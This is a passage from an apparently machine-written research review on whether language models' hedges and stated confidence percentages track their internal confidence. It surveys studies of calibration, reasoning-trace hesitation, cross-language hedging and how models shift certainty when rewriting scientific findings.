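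Adding a request for hedges to the prompts raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62 when the best wording was used for each dataset. No single wording worked best for all models. Liu, Yona and colleagues then wrote more elaborate prompts, a method called MetaFaith. The most successful version describes the model as good at sensing its own certainty and includes examples of hedges. On one set of trivia questions, it raised GPT-4o-Mini's cMFG from 0.57 with a simple request to 0.75, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to about 0.73. Accuracy stayed much the same across the datasets, and people who compared the responses preferred the MetaFaith ones 83% of the time.

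The scores alone can't show how much of the gain came from better-placed hedges. When Liu, Yona and colleagues removed the description of self-knowledge from the prompts but left in the advice on hedging, GPT-4o-Mini still scored about 0.69 and retained almost two thirds of the full gain. Llama 3.1 70B retained more than three quarters. Encouraging the models to use a wider range of hedges therefore accounts for much of the improvement. A model would also get the top score, 0.75, by writing "maybe" in every answer, though these models probably did not go that far.

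These results also depend on how decisiveness is scored. Liu, Yona and colleagues added common hedges to 300 answers and compared each judge's ratings with the probabilities that people assign to those hedges. Their own judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ones, compared with 0.21 for the original set-up from Yona and colleagues. The lower correlation makes the 2024 results on requested hedges less certain, but it hardly affects the finding on unprompted ones, because no judge is needed to see that an answer contains no hedge.

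### A model's own use of "probably"

All these scores assume that a hedge means what people take it to mean. But a model might write "perhaps" when it is 90% sure and "probably" when it is 60% sure. It would score badly, but a reader who learned its habits could still interpret its hedges, as a doctor can learn what a particular radiologist means by "may". Two studies examined whether models use hedges consistently with meanings of their own. Both asked the models to hedge, so neither measures unprompted hedging.

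In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) defined the meaning of a phrase as the share of answers containing it that are correct. If a model is right in 80% of the answers where it writes "fairly certain", the phrase means 80% for that model. They calculated these values for seven models on seven datasets and used them to predict accuracy on new questions.

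The predictions were off by about 8 percentage points on average when the new questions came from the same dataset, but by about 18 points when they came from a different one. When the models gave their confidence as a number instead, the error was about 17 points. So a reader who has learned what a model's phrases mean for legal questions can't rely on those meanings for medical ones.

Even the ranking of phrases by accuracy changed between datasets. Answers with "probably" might be correct more often than answers with "possibly" in one dataset and less often in another. The average correlation between the rankings in different datasets was only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time. The accuracy of answers with a given phrase tended to rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset (average correlation 0.76). Much of the apparent link between a phrase and accuracy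 therefore reflected how hard that kind of question was, which a reader may already know.

Within a dataset, the phrases did differ in accuracy, but some of this was noise. Liu, Zong and colleagues included phrases that occurred as few as ten times, and ten answers are too few to tell 60% accuracy from 80%. The spread in accuracy between phrases (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 0.20. It fell to 0.12 when they kept only phrases that occurred at least 100 times, so common phrases differed in accuracy, but not by much.

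*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* applies the same idea to internal confidence. For each phrase, the researchers averaged the model's confidence, estimated by repeated sampling, over all the sentences that contained the phrase, and called the result the phrase's marker internal confidence. They treated the absence of a hedge as a phrase with its own value. The study covers 11 datasets and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the system prompt, the researchers told the models to answer succinctly and to use at most one hedge per sentence, when uncertain.

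The study has seven measures of how stable and distinct these values are.

| What is measured | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|
| Average error when predicting confidence on new questions from the same dataset | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| The same error on a different dataset | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| Spread of one phrase's values across datasets (standard deviation ÷ mean) | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Spread between phrases within a dataset (standard deviation ÷ mean) | 0.08 to 0.29 |
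| Agreement between datasets on the order of the phrases (correlation) | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation between a phrase's value and the model's accuracy on the dataset | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| Correlation between a phrase's value and the model's cMFG on the dataset | −0.66 to 0.68 |

As with accuracy, a phrase's value carried over less well to other datasets than to new questions from the same dataset. A small prediction error also doesn't always mean that the phrases are informative. If a model is about 90% confident whatever it writes, predicting 90% for every phrase will be nearly right, even though the phrases convey nothing. This may partly explain why Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the smallest spread between phrases, also had some of the smallest errors in the study.

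Much of the agreement on the order of the phrases came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences, which weakens what looks like the best evidence for a private vocabulary. The correlation was at least 0.68 for most models, but without the unhedged sentences it fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A few models kept their order, including Qwen3-1.7B, whose correlation stayed at about 0.78.

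The objection is therefore partly right. When asked to hedge, these models tend to be less confident in the sentences they hedge than in the others, and some phrases go with clearly lower confidence than others. The larger models seem to have a few distinct levels of confidence. But a reader could not reliably assign one level to a model's "perhaps" and another to its "probably", because the meanings shift with the kind of question.

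The study also suggests that a model's hedges may be of two kinds. Some phrases accompanied low confidence and seemed to express real doubt. Others accompanied high confidence, so a reader would infer doubt about an answer that the model gave almost every time. The researchers suggest that models may add the second kind automatically. If so, hedging is partly a sign of uncertainty and partly a habit, even within one model's answers to one kind of question.

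The researchers also gave four of the models a MetaFaith-style prompt, and the spread between phrases shrank in all four. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.29 to 0.13. Readers could therefore infer less about the model's confidence from its choice of phrase. This fits the suspicion that such prompts raise cMFG partly by making models hedge more evenly, rather than by helping them choose the right hedge.

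### Hesitation in reasoning traces

Many recent models write out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. These traces are full of phrases such as "wait" and "maybe I should check". In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) examined whether such hesitation reflects internal confidence. They scored the decisiveness of each step and compared it with three estimates of confidence. The first uses token probabilities, the second also uses the network's activations, and the third uses repeated sampling. For the third, they kept the trace up to a given step, had the model write the next part ten times, and counted how often the new versions agreed with the original step.

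The three estimates give different results for the same traces. Across whole traces, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.63 with token probabilities but only 0.10 with repeated sampling. The higher figure may overstate how well hesitation tracks doubt about the content, because token probabilities may partly reflect wording. A model that could begin a sentence with "maybe", "perhaps" or "wait" splits probability among them, so each gets less even if the model's confidence in what follows is high.

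The strongest sign that hesitation can be a matter of style comes from comparing two ordinary chatbots with the same chatbots after further training on reasoning traces generated by DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence from activations | Confidence from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
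| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

After the training, both models sounded far less certain. Llama's confidence rose on both estimates, while Qwen's rose on one and fell on the other, though by much less than its decisiveness fell. The models seem to have picked up DeepSeek-R1's hesitant manner without a matching drop in confidence. However, Gani and colleagues did not report repeated sampling for these pairs, and their results show that the choice of estimate matters a lot. The traces also became about nine times as long. A model that writes "maybe I should check" and then checks may be following a useful procedure, whether or not it doubts the final answer.

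Hesitation in a trace is also a poor guide to whether the answer is right. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output got 76% of legal questions right and 6% of a set of very hard expert questions, but its wording was about equally decisive on both (0.67 and 0.68). Its confidence, estimated from token probabilities, was also similar (0.67 and 0.73). Its wording matched its confidence fairly well, but neither reflected how much harder the expert questions were.

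Gani and colleagues tested a baseline prompt that did not ask for hedges and two prompts that did, including one of the MetaFaith type. Asking for hedges improved accuracy but left average faithfulness almost unchanged on all three estimates. The overall faithfulness scores, mostly between 0.65 and 0.80, are higher than those in earlier studies, but Gani and colleagues calculated them differently. To avoid empty groups, they averaged only over the range of confidence that a model uses. With this method, a model whose confidence is spread evenly from 0.6 to 1 can score 0.8 just by always sounding certain.

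### Confident answers on thin evidence

A model could get a perfect faithfulness score even if its hedges did not reflect the evidence. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned a falsehood from conspiracy channels and is very confident of it. Its wording is faithful if it states the falsehood flatly, whereas hedging because the claim is probably false would misrepresent its confidence. They accept this because they want the wording to report the model's internal state, which a model can in principle express even when it cannot determine whether a claim is true.

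The same thing can happen without any falsehood. Suppose one trial with 30 patients found that a supplement improves sleep, and hundreds of websites repeated the result. A model that learned from those websites may answer "yes, it improves sleep" in all 20 samples, so its confidence is 1 and the flat answer gets a faithfulness score of 1. The answer that the supplement "may improve sleep, according to one small trial" describes the evidence much better, but it might have a decisiveness of 0.5 and would then score only 0.5.

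Most of the questions in these studies also have one documented answer, such as the producer of a film or the solution to a mathematical problem. Yona and colleagues left out ambiguous questions. The models were often unsure, but the evidence was seldom in dispute. A model that hedged only when the evidence was weak would therefore have had little reason to hedge, and its cMFG would have been close to 0.5, about the same as a model that never hedges.

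## Confidence that models state when asked

Researchers can ask a model how sure it is instead of looking for hedges, and they call the reply verbalised confidence. It is usually too high, but in many models it separates right answers from wrong ones better than unprompted hedges do. A model that can state its confidence well on request may still not use "probably" informatively when nobody has asked, because the request changes what the model writes.

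### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask for a percentage. A model asked what year Krakatoa erupted might answer "1883, 95%". The researcher can also supply a list of phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", and assign each a probability in advance. In the third method, free wording, the researcher asks the model to hedge when it is unsure, and someone converts the hedges into numbers later.

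Researchers can ask a model for its confidence before it attempts a task, in the same message as its answer, or after it has answered. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article for Carnegie Mellon University, describes a study in which people and four language models estimated beforehand how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions and predicting American football results. Both the people and the models tended to overestimate how well they would do.

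Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) summarise the early work in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Lin and colleagues (2022) taught models to express confidence in their answers, for example as "80%". Tian and colleagues (2023) showed that prompting alone could produce well-calibrated confidence on short factual questions. In the models they tested, which were trained on human feedback, stated confidence could be better calibrated than token probabilities, although a plain request still produced overconfident replies. Xiong and colleagues (2023) got better calibration by prompting the model to reason about its answer step by step than by only asking for a rating, but methods based on internal probabilities were more accurate than either.

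### Percentages from recent models

Overconfidence has persisted in newer models. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) tested commercially available models in a preregistered study. On average, the models' stated confidence was higher than their accuracy. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest.

This pattern would appear if models barely adjusted their percentages to task difficulty. A model that gives 85% every time is overconfident on questions it gets right half the time and underconfident on those it gets right 95% of the time. Michael and colleagues found more nuanced estimates in reasoning models, so some models adjust their percentages more than others.

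*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. A stated percentage, like a stock hedge, can therefore be a habit rather than a sign of how uncertain the model is.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 leading models for their confidence and scored the replies with the Brier score. For each answer, this is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, a right one scores 0.01, and a lower average is better.

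The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline that ffrench-Constant and colleagues call "calibrated-random". A fairly accurate model can easily score this badly if it is overconfident. A model that gets 70% of its answers right but always states 99% confidence has a Brier score of about 0.29. Guessing at random among four options and reporting 25% confidence would give a better score, about 0.19.

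### A dataset of hedges rated by people

Percentages are easy to score, but people rarely ask for them in conversation. To make hedges as easy to score, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected human ratings of whole sentences rather than single words.

The researchers took 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and had four models write ten sentences per question at each of five confidence levels, producing 40,000 sentences. Five workers from an online marketplace rated each of 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100. Some workers made obvious mistakes, such as giving 100 to a refusal to answer, so the researchers discarded any rating more than one standard deviation from the most reliable workers' average for that confidence level. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. The final test set contains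 the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues then trained a small language model, which they call a mapper, to predict a sentence's average rating. They trained it on sentences that had fewer than three ratings. Its root mean squared error on the test set was about 7 points out of 100. GPT-5's error was about 14 points when it was asked directly for a score, and about 17 when it used the decisiveness prompt from Yona and colleagues.

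The filtering probably makes the mapper look better than it is. Discarding three quarters of the ratings removed some real disagreement along with the careless answers, leaving ratings close to the average for each level. Tao, Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that readers could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean either 30% or 70%. The test set also contains only 64 sentences written to express high confidence, so it is a weak test of how well the mapper handles the confident wording that models often use.

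### Hedges, percentages and sampling compared

Tao, Yeh and colleagues used the mapper to compare hedges with other signals of confidence. They used AUROC to measure how well each signal separated correct answers from incorrect ones, and expected calibration error (ECE) to measure calibration. To calculate ECE, they grouped answers by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that always conveys 95% confidence and is right 40% of the time has an ECE of 0.55.

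The table averages the SimpleQA results for the eight models that have figures for all four signals.

| Signal | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges, plain question | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Hedges, on request | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Percentages, on request | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.37 | 0.73 |

Asking models to hedge lowered ECE and raised AUROC. The lower ECE could come from more hedging alone, because models get many SimpleQA questions wrong (GPT-5 mini gets only about 20% right) and less confident wording matches their accuracy better. But hedging every answer equally wouldn't raise AUROC, so the requested wording must also separate right answers from wrong ones better.

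Some of that improvement may come from refusals. Tao, Yeh and colleagues counted replies such as "I don't know the answer" as zero confidence when calculating AUROC, but left them out of the ECE. A model that refuses many questions it would have got wrong can have a high AUROC even if it never hedges an answer. This might explain why GPT-5 mini scored 0.76 on SimpleQA with a plain question, but only 0.54 and 0.57 on two easier question sets.

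Repeated sampling was the best signal on average, but it requires many answers to each question. Token probabilities take less computation, but they are available only when the model's provider reveals them. On SimpleQA, they had a higher AUROC than requested hedges, at 0.71 compared with 0.56 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.78 compared with 0.70 for Qwen3-235B. They were less well calibrated than the hedges in both models. For Qwen3-235B, their ECE was 0.43, compared with 0.19 for the hedges.

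The averages don't show how much the models differed. Claude Sonnet 4's requested hedges had an AUROC of 0.82, but its percentages did no better than chance, at 0.49. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, with 0.53 for requested hedges and 0.72 for percentages. Whether a model appears able to identify its doubtful answers can therefore depend on how it is asked for its confidence.

An earlier study found a clearer advantage for hedges. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The hedges models gave when asked beat percentages and token probabilities by roughly 10% on both ECE and AUROC. But a single prompt asked for both the hedge and the percentage, so the model could match one to the other. The language model that scored the hedges also tended to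 rate replies that ignored the instructions as highly uncertain. Small models often gave such replies to questions they got wrong, which raised the AUROC of their hedges even when they had expressed no doubt.

Tao, Dong and colleagues also found almost no relation between a model's ECE and its AUROC when they scored hedges. The AUROC was over 10% higher in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in those such as law and history.

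### The same word, different numbers

A hedge can mislead even when it matches the model's confidence, because the reader may take it to mean a different probability. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions. They compared the results with averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled from 20 studies of people.

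On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. They agreed closely with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37. Some people take this word to mean close to zero, and others close to 50.

Models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people for most of the other expressions. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 and the models' to about 96, so the models were about five points higher per word. If a model writes that side effects are "unlikely" when it puts the risk at 25%, a patient who takes the word to mean 20% will underestimate that risk. The gap seemed slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" than for positive ones, but the evidence was weak. The human figures come from old studies, and people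 may use the words differently now.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. A model that turns 70 into "likely" and "likely" into 75 has an error of 5. The average error was 4.5 for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.0 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Four models, including GPT-5.4 nano, had average errors above 25, so they would have done better by answering 50 every time.

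This test uses a number given in the prompt rather than the model's own confidence. GPT-5.5 can translate 70% into a word and back quite accurately, but that doesn't show that it uses the same word when it is about 70% sure of an answer. Earlier studies of models' own hedges found that the confidence behind a phrase often changed with the kind of question.

In the journal *npj Complexity*, researchers reported a wider mismatch between models and people. One of the researchers wrote in Fortune (2026) that chatbots do not assess the odds as people do when they use words such as "probable" and "likely". According to the Romanian news site TechRider.ro, models and people agreed on extreme terms such as "impossible" but differed on those in between. For instance, a model might use a word to mean an 80% chance when a person would take it to mean about 65%. These figures are an illustration rather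 than an average, so they don't contradict the smaller gaps that Petridis and colleagues found.

The *npj Complexity* study also varied the prompts. Replacing "he" with "she" could make a model's estimates more rigid, and switching from English to Chinese could also change them. The researchers attribute the pronoun effect to bias in the training data. The pronoun doesn't affect the meaning of "probably", so a model that interpreted the word consistently should give the same estimates with either pronoun.

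The change of language is harder to interpret, because people may also understand a Chinese expression and its English translation differently. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to an earlier comparison of GPT-4's readings in Chinese with those of people in the United States. Showing that the model was at fault would require comparing its readings in each language with those of that language's native speakers.

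### When a model's beliefs change its reading

Belem and colleagues tested whether models can judge how sure someone else is. They gave 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thought rain was. The sentences used 14 uncertainty expressions and concerned things participants could not check. Ten language models then did the same task, and seven agreed with the most common human readings more closely than the average person did.

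The models did worse with statements that they could classify as true or false. If Sonia thinks it "likely" that a city is the capital of Peru, the word should convey the same confidence whether the city is Lima or Cusco. But the six best models gave numbers averaging 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones. For "possible", the difference was almost 50 points. People showed a much smaller difference. A check with 400 more statements found the same effect in nine of the ten models.

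In one example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages in which scientists called a finding "probable". It used "conclude" for the passage on human causes of climate change, but "suggests" and "possible" for the one linking vaccination to autism. The passages had the same structure and the same hedge, so register alone doesn't explain the difference. ChatGPT seems to have adjusted the wording to its own confidence in each claim. The second headline is closer to the scientific consensus, but it misreports how sure the scientists in the passage were.

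These models date from 2024 or earlier. The later test by Petridis and colleagues doesn't show whether newer models still have this problem, because it used expressions on their own, without any statement to believe or disbelieve.

### What readers infer from the wording

Steyvers and colleagues examined how much of a model's internal confidence its responses convey to readers. In their first experiment, participants saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers estimated the models' internal confidence from token probabilities, which the participants did not see.

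| Model | AUROC of internal confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers could. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the answers' reliability. Few readers had expert knowledge of these questions, so they had to rely mainly on the explanations, which seem to have conveyed little of the models' uncertainty.

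In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence fell as the stated doubt increased. Longer explanations made them more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers respond to a hedge even when it has nothing to do with the model's confidence.

The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated correct answers from incorrect ones. But this was a simulation based on existing responses, and no participant used a model that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions also did not become more accurate. They had learned when to distrust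 the model, but usually didn't know the right answer themselves.

### How stated confidence differs from ordinary hedging

Verbalised confidence and unprompted hedges can both express doubt, but they differ in several ways.

| | Verbalised confidence | Unprompted hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The prompt or training calls for it | The model adds it unasked |
| Scale | Usually 0–100%, or a fixed list of phrases | Open wording without agreed values |
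| Target | Usually the whole answer | Often one claim or part of a claim |
| Social function | Mainly to report how reliable the answer is | May also soften the claim or fit the register |
| Scoring | Compare the number with the outcome | First decide what the wording conveys |

Knowing which claim a hedge or percentage applies to matters most in long answers. Suppose a model writes, "The bridge opened in 1932, probably after a strike delayed the work. I am 80% sure." The hedge applies only to the effect of the strike, while the percentage could refer to the date, the strike or both. A wrong date could therefore count against the percentage but not the hedge. Short factual questions avoid this difficulty because their answers usually contain only one claim.

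Stating a confidence level also shares some social functions with hedging. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) describes how people state their confidence so that a team can recognise which decisions to trust. A person asked for a percentage has less reason to soften a claim than someone correcting a colleague, but may still give a low number out of modesty. A model asked for a number has to state how confident it is, but its answer can still reflect habit, as with the small models that nearly always report maximum confidence.

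A researcher who converts hedges into probabilities must also decide how to score answers that contain no hedge. Scoring "The bridge opened in 1932" as a claim of near certainty may be wrong, because people often make plain statements without meaning that they are 99% sure. Asking the model for a percentage with every answer avoids this problem.

Because of these differences, a model can be well calibrated when asked for its confidence and still hedge uninformatively. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, giving 90% confidence on 50 of them and getting 45 right, and giving 50% confidence on the other 50 and getting 25 right. Its percentages are perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of about 0.74. When not asked for its confidence, it gives the same answers but writes "probably" in ten from each group, regardless of whether they are right. Of the 20 hedged answers, 6 are wrong, and of the 80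 unhedged ones, 24 are wrong. Both error rates are 30%, so the hedges don't help a reader judge which answers are more likely to be wrong.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues report a less extreme case. Claude Sonnet 4's wording had an AUROC of 0.62 when it simply answered the questions and 0.82 when it was told to hedge if unsure. The model could therefore produce a useful signal, but a user who asks an ordinary question gets the weaker one. Asking for confidence can also produce a worse signal, since the percentages Claude Sonnet 4 gave on request separated right answers from wrong ones less well than its unprompted wording did.

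To test directly whether a model's hedges match its stated confidence, researchers could collect its ordinary answers, remove the hedges, and then ask in a new conversation how confident it is in each answer. If the hedges were still in the context, the model might convert its own "probably" into "70%", and the two measures would agree even if it had used the word only as a convention of style.

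## Experiments that change the wording, the setting or the evidence

Experiments that change only the register or only the evidence can test whether hedging reflects uncertainty or style more directly than a correlation between hedges and errors can. Changing the language or genre strongly affects how firmly models word the same content. Few researchers have varied the strength of the evidence, and most of those measured something other than hedging.

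### The same questions in five languages

Translating a chemistry question changes the register but not the evidence, since the answer is the same in every language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Earlier linguistic research had found that Japanese speakers favour weak phrases such as "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers use more phrases that strengthen a claim. Each prompt included ten sample answers, five that sounded sure and five unsure, with phrases collected from crowdworkers for that language. Three raters per language then graded the phrases in GPT-4o's own answers as weak, moderate or strong.

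GPT-4o broadly followed the human customs. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak, compared with about 4% in English. Strong phrases made up 80% in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English.

Differences in accuracy can't explain why the wording varied between languages. GPT-4o got 81% of the questions right in English, 78% in German, 77% in Japanese and 76% in Mandarin. If its wording had followed its accuracy, it would have sounded most certain in English and least certain in Mandarin. GPT-4o was also only slightly more accurate when it used a strong phrase, and the Llama models showed no significant difference.

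This is good evidence that register affects a model's choice of phrase, but the prompts required a phrase in every answer, so it doesn't show how often models hedge unprompted. The sample phrases also differed between languages. A phrase that Japanese crowdworkers offered as "sure" may be milder than its English counterpart, and the model could have copied it. Each language also had its own raters, whose agreement was modest (kappa between 0.26 and 0.45).

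More hedging in Japanese than in English doesn't necessarily convey more doubt. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual people the beginnings of answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. A writer who wants to convey the same confidence in both languages may therefore need to hedge more in Japanese.

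### Phrases added to the prompt

In an older experiment, described in *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added 50 different phrases to the same trivia questions. A prompt might read "What is the capital of France? I think it's…", and the model supplied the rest. People who say "I'm certain it's" are usually right more often than people who are guessing, so one might expect more correct answers after that phrase.

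GPT-3 was more accurate after phrases that express doubt than after phrases that express certainty, averaging 47% and 40% respectively. On one set of questions, its accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Much of the gap came from verbs such as "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true. GPT-4 had a smaller gap, with 82% accuracy after expressions of doubt and 79% after expressions of certainty.

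Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto looked for an explanation in posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites in a widely used training dataset. "I'm sure" and "It must be" occurred 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" occurred 222 times per million words in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help write "I'm sure it's a simple error", while those answering often use "I think" to correct them politely. A model trained on such posts could learn that correct information tends to follow a hedge, whether or not the writer was in doubt.

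Percentages had a similar effect. Accuracy usually fell when the phrase in the prompt changed from "90% sure" to "100% sure". In a sample of 100 uses of "100%" from the same websites, 22 expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and three expressed certainty.

This explanation is plausible but untested, since the researchers did not train a model on altered posts to see whether the effect changed. The experiment also shows only how hedges in a prompt affect answers, so it doesn't explain when a model itself hedges. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) reports a later test with similar phrases. Correct answers stayed consistent whichever phrase the researchers added, but incorrect answers clearly did not. Added phrases may therefore matter most when the model has no firm answer.

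### Personas and rewritten dilemmas

Researchers can also change the register by giving the model a personality, but this can easily change the task too. One prompt that Liu, Yona and colleagues tested gives the model "a shy and bashful personality" and then tells it to use hedging language. If the model hedges more, it may just be following the instruction to hedge.

*What's the Difference?* (2025) examines answers to opinion questions from models given personas that don't mention hedging, such as a conservative person who is cautious about change. With one combination of prompt and persona, 20% of the answers were neither of the two expected and used words such as "partially", "some" and "may". But people with different values hold different opinions, so a persona can change what the model says as well as how firmly it says it.

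Experimenters can change a user's tone without changing the facts. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes a study by Jackson and colleagues (2025) in which models were less likely to explain probabilities to users who used anxious words. A user's anxiety doesn't change the odds they ask about, so the models were reacting to the user's tone. However, a model that leaves out an explanation of the odds hasn't necessarily removed a hedge.

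*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measured hedging in models' explanations of their moral judgments. The study took 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one as a first-person and a third-person account without the forum's jargon. Four other models then decided who was at fault and explained why. The study scored each explanation as boosters minus hedges per 100 words. By this measure, the explanations became more confident, with the score rising by an average of 0.048 for the first-person versions and 0.082 for the third-person versions.

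These effects are very small. A rise of 0.082 is about one extra booster, or one fewer hedge, every 1,200 words. The instructions to the models changed to fit each format, so the rewritten story may not be the only cause. The models also reached a different verdict on 24.3% of the rewritten dilemmas, compared with about 8% when they judged the original again. Some explanations therefore supported a different conclusion, which may have been easier to state firmly.

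### The same finding as a paraphrase and as news

The best way to test the effect of genre is to have a model rewrite a given sentence, which keeps the content fixed. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase 397 sentences about scientific findings, or to rewrite them as if for *The New York Times*. The models also paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports, or simplified them for patients. GPT-5.4 mini compared each new version with its original, both unlabelled, and judged which sounded more certain. On a sample of 240 pairs, its judgements correlated better with the average human judgement (0.47) than a typical person's did (0.34).

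The table shows how often the new version sounded more certain or less certain than the original.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
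| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

All five models changed the certainty of a finding more often when rewriting it as news than when paraphrasing it. On average, 39.7% of the news versions sounded more certain than the original, compared with 26.7% of the paraphrases, while about 24% of each sounded less certain. Asking for news therefore made the wording firmer although the finding was the same. Larger models had this problem too. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the sentences it rewrote as news.

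Writing for non-experts doesn't always have this effect. Four of the five models changed the certainty of radiology sentences less often when simplifying them for patients than when paraphrasing them.

Belem, Wu and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the conventions of each genre, since science journalists tend to write confidently and radiologists have established ways of expressing degrees of doubt. They also tested another explanation, that models strengthen claims they believe and soften claims they doubt. They asked the models whether they believed each scientific claim, but found no meaningful correlation between the answers and the changes in certainty (about −0.1).

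Genre conventions can't be the whole explanation, because the plain paraphrases also changed the certainty of many sentences. The models also changed certainty more often than journalists did. GPT-5.4 mini judged that only 23.9% of journalists' sentences about the same findings differed in certainty from the original, even though the journalists hadn't been asked to preserve the meaning of individual sentences.

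A request for a news story may also imply that the model should leave out qualifications. When the researchers added instructions to preserve the meaning and certainty and to invent nothing, the average share of sentences with changed certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9% for news and from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases. The gap between the genres shrank from about 14 percentage points to about 2. The models could therefore avoid most of the extra changes in the news versions when instructed to, but did not do so by default.

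### Summaries that are broader than the study

A summary can also overstate the evidence without dropping a hedge. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it applied to a whole category of people or things without specifying how many, if it reported a result in the present tense, or if it recommended an action. For example, "the drug reduces pain" is broad, while "the drug reduced pain in 60% of participants" is narrow.

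Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of the same abstracts did.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
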